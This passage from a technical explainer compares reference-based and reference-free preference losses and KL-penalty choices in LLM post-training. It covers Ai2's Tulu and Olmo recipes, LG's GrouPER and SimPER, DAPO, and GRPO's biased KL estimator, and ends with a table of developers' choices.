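| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model. Five of its six settings beat both SimPO runs, so the number of attempts does not fully explain SimPO's low scores. But its own scores varied greatly with the settings. With three passes through the data and the same learning rate, it scored 46.8 at β = 2 and 53.4 at β = 5. Using one pass instead of three raised the β = 5 score to 57.3.

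The best DPO run also made about four times as many updates as either SimPO run at the same learning rate, because each run made one pass over the data and DPO used batches of 32 pairs while SimPO used batches of 128. No two runs differ only in whether they have a reference, so the comparison supports Ai2's choice of recipe but doesn't show how much the reference contributed.

The result may be consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that SimPO models beat DPO in chat comparisons. AlpacaEval, a chat comparison, is only one of about a dozen tests in Ai2's suite, and one of Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 models lost much of its accuracy in maths after SimPO training.

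Ai2 preferred length-normalised DPO to PPO partly because it is simpler and faster. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on eight GPUs.

Lambert, first author on *Tulu 3*, writes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, and cites *Tulu 3* as part of the evidence. Some of Ai2's results are evidence against this. Changing the model that judged the training pairs moved the average score by at most 0.7 points, and the data mixes that Ai2 lists differed by 1.7 points, while the best SimPO and length-normalised DPO runs differed by 4.4. These results don't refute Lambert, because the data mixes overlap heavily, but a badly chosen β lowered the score more than a different judge did.

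### LG's reference-free losses

In *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026), LG AI Research uses one preference loss with a reference model and one without. For vision tasks it chose standard DPO, with summed log-probabilities and β at 0.1, because a reference model makes optimisation stable. For text it chose the reference-free GrouPER, because this loss makes better use of prompts with several rejected responses.

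Let $P(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, as in ORPO. For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, GrouPER minimises

$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,P(y_i).$$

The weight $A_i$ runs from 1 for the response with the highest reward to −1 for the one with the lowest. LG uses groups of four responses. If the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0 and −1. With two responses, the loss is the same as SimPER's up to a constant factor. LG used SimPER for an earlier model, described in *EXAONE 4.0* (2025).

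Dividing each response's probability by its probability under a reference uniform over tokens would multiply every $P(y)$ by the vocabulary size. That would change the scale of the loss but not where the minimum is, so GrouPER, like SimPO, is compatible with such a reference, although LG does not derive GrouPER from one.

These losses also restrain training in a way that DPO does not. The gradient of $P(y)$ is $P(y)$ times the gradient of the average log-probability, so the downward push on a rejected response weakens as the response becomes less likely. At an average log-probability of −5 per token, the push is about 55 times weaker than at −1. By then, training mostly raises the probability of the preferred response, much as a supervised term would.

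For EXAONE 4.0, LG applied SimPER to the model's own responses after reinforcement learning. In the first of two rounds, LG used the shortest correct response to each reasoning problem as the preferred one, aiming to shorten the model's reasoning without making it less accurate. Reference-free training therefore need not lengthen answers when the data favour short ones. The second round trained the model on general preferences and on keeping to one language, and LG reused some of the first round's data to keep training stable.

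### Dropping the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

*DAPO* (2025) modifies GRPO for problems with checkable answers. Its objective has neither a KL term nor an entropy bonus, so the policy has no reference, not even a uniform one. DAPO keeps the clipping rule and penalises overlong responses through the reward.

Other developers copied the change. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to produce very long reasoning, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Reinforce-Rej, which drops both KL and entropy regularisation. Alibaba's Qwen team developed Group Sequence Policy Optimization, whose Hugging Face settings, mentioned earlier, have β at zero.

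By the time of Olmo 3, Ai2 called removing the KL penalty common practice. Its researchers say that this allows freer updates and that they saw no overoptimisation or instability as a result. This is notable because about 20% of the reasoning model's prompts were general chat, where another language model scored the answers. A policy can exploit such a judge more easily than a program that compares numbers.

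Dropping the KL penalty makes sense when a model is learning to reason, because long chains of reasoning may be rare in the SFT model's output and a penalty for leaving that model then opposes part of what the developer wants. DAPO drops the penalty but keeps clipping. For EXAONE 4.0, LG kept a KL penalty to preserve what the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning. It removed clipping instead, because clipping can block updates to rare tokens that begin a new line of reasoning.

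In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek kept the KL penalty but varied its strength by subject, after finding that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in areas such as mathematics. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, Moonshot's Kimi team also added a KL penalty to its 2025 method. NVIDIA kept a very weak KL penalty and reset the reference from time to time.

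### When a KL penalty does not restrain the policy

The effect of a KL penalty depends on how the code estimates it, so knowing that a developer used one is not enough to tell how strongly the reference constrained the policy. GRPO estimates the KL divergence by averaging $\rho-1-\log\rho$, where $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ is the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. This estimate is correct on average, but training depends on its gradient, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows is biased.

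The bias is easiest to see in how hard each version pushes down the log-probability of a sampled token:

| Token's probability | True KL penalty, $-\log\rho$ | GRPO's version, $1-\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 0.5, reference 0.00001 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Policy 0.00001, reference 0.9 | −11.4 | about −90,000 |

In the first row, the policy has moved to producing text the reference almost never would, and GRPO's version pulls it back with less than a tenth of the correct strength. In the second row, which repeats the earlier example of NVIDIA's KL spikes, GRPO's version pulls far too strongly.

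DeepSeek corrected the bias by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. At the start of an update, the gradient of that ratio contributes $\rho-1-\log\rho$ to the push. Adding the original $1-\rho$ gives the correct value, $-\log\rho$. DeepSeek says the change made convergence more stable.

A simpler estimate, $-\log\rho$, works correctly when developers subtract it from the reward. If they put it in the loss instead, its gradient averages zero and the penalty only adds noise. Two developers could therefore publish the same β even if only one of them trained with an effective anchor. The Kimi team's version uses half the square of $\log\rho$, whose gradient has the right average when the samples come from the current policy.

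### What developers' choices can show

The table lists the choices, newest first.

| Model or method | Date | Stage | Loss or penalty | Pretrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | Nov 2026 | Preferences | DPO, averaged, β = 5 | Yes |
| EXAONE 4.5, vision | Apr 2026 | Preferences | DPO, summed, β = 0.1 | Yes |
| EXAONE 4.5, text | Apr 2026 | Preferences | GrouPER, averaged | No |
| Olmo 3 | Dec 2025 | Preferences | DPO | Yes |
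| Olmo 3 | Dec 2025 | Reinforcement learning | No KL penalty | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Corrected KL penalty | Yes, weak or absent in some subjects |
| LFM2 | Nov 2025 | Preferences | Family of averaged losses, β = 5 | Yes |
| EXAONE 4.0 | Jul 2025 | Preferences | SimPER, averaged | No |
| EXAONE 4.0 | Jul 2025 | Reinforcement learning | KL penalty, no clipping | Yes |
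| NVIDIA's 1.5B reasoning model | Jul 2025 | Reinforcement learning | KL penalty, β = 0.0001 | Yes, with resets |
| UloRL | Jul 2025 | Reinforcement learning | No KL penalty | No |
| DAPO | Mar 2025 | Reinforcement learning | No KL penalty | No |
| Tulu 3 | Nov 2024 | Preferences | DPO, averaged, β = 5 | Yes |

None of these developers describes the reference as uniform. Those who omit the reference say they use a reference-free loss or no KL penalty. The idea of a uniform reference comes from papers that derive the losses and from software documentation, and it does not seem to have influenced decisions to omit the reference.

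The compute required to run the reference probably explains some of the difference between the two stages. Storing the reference's log-probabilities in advance works only for fixed pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses during training and the reference has to score them, so dropping the reference saves compute throughout the run.

Developers may also choose β partly out of habit. Ai2 tried four values for length-normalised DPO and settled on 5, and the recipes for LFM2 and Limite 1B use the same value. Each team may have tuned β separately, but developers also tend to copy such settings from recipes that worked. The shared value is therefore weaker evidence that 5 works well than several independent tests would be.

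Ai2 is the only developer in the table that published a comparison of preference losses with and without a reference. That comparison, for Tulu 3, also changed several other settings. The table leaves out some of the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about the losses and penalties they use, so the leading laboratories may not do what open developers do.
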